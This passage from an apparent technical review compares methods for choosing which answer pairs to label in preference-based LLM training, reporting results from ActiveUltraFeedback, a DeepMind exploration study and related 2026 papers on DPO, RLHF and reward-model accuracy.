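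Other ways of choosing pairs have produced much larger gains. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and compared nine ways of choosing a pair for a language model to label. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, with DPO on each data set, and separately trained a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

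| How the pair is chosen | Mean gain on four benchmarks | Gain in reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain result (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that may be the best (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One answer that may be the best, one that may be the worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
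| A small and a large Qwen model, with no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the benchmark column and 0.02 in the reward-model column as significant. By these thresholds, standard dueling-bandit methods did worse than random selection for DPO. Double Thompson sampling found good answers, but it often paired two strong ones, and such comparisons add little to DPO training. 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 chosen at random. Low regret during learning therefore does not reliably predict which data will train the best model.

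The last row shows that a large quality gap can help even without active learning. Always pairing the same two Qwen models and assuming that the larger one wins gave the best benchmark average, mostly because of one benchmark. But this method did badly for reward models and when the researchers replaced DPO with IPO. Random selection did much better with IPO than with DPO, though only with large data sets. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best methods and needed fewer comparisons.

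The study didn't include AE-Borda-DPO. That method may get some of the benefit of a quality gap by accident, because it pairs a promising answer from the improving model with an answer from the weaker SFT model.

Oh and colleagues also selected pairs with a large estimated gap, so the gap alone can't explain why the two studies disagree. A likely reason is that thirty different models produce both excellent and poor answers, while several samples from one model are often alike. Melikidze and colleagues also estimated quality with a separate reward model instead of the DPO reward.

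A good reward model may make active selection worthwhile even when all the answers come from one model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each prompt, the model generates 16 answers, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the result of every possible comparison. The method collects a label for the pair whose predicted result varies most across the ensemble, which avoids using labels on paraphrases. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

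With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. This tenfold reduction in labels comes both from actively selecting pairs and from updating the reward model and policy continuously instead of collecting all the data first. Asghari and colleagues also tested continuous updates with random pairs, and conclude that the updates and the active selection each help a great deal. They extrapolate that the reduction would reach a thousandfold at a million labels. In their trials, methods that update the policy without a reward model, as AE-Borda-DPO does, were not competitive.

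The policy update in this system is closely related to a Borda score. It changes an answer's probability in proportion to how far its predicted chance of beating another answer is above or below one half. With this signal alone, performance improved at first and then fell sharply. Adding a small positive constant prevented the fall. This supports Zhang and Ranganath's finding that successful optimisation can matter more than the choice of objective. For DPO, they recommend keeping the saved version of the model with the highest win rate instead of the one with the lowest loss.

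Two more papers report gains over existing methods. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a bonus for answers unlike those in past data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) chooses which pairs to compare using a rule whose guarantee adapts to how hard the particular problem is, and reports more accurate reward models.

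Little of this evidence concerns preferences that no single reward can explain. Asghari and colleagues simulated people with a Bradley–Terry model, and the labeller in *ActiveUltraFeedback* scored each answer separately, so neither set of preferences could contain a cycle. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) looks for the best distribution of pairs to label for DPO, because extra answers cost little and human labels cost a lot. If a Bradley–Terry reward exists and the model can represent it, the distribution of pairs affects only the precision of the fit. Otherwise it can also change which answer ranks first, as in the running example.

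Actively selecting comparisons may help less when the labels come from people than when they are simulated. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on simulated control tasks. With crowdsourced human labels, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection. The researchers suspect that the annotators held conflicting preferences, which the single-reward models couldn't represent.
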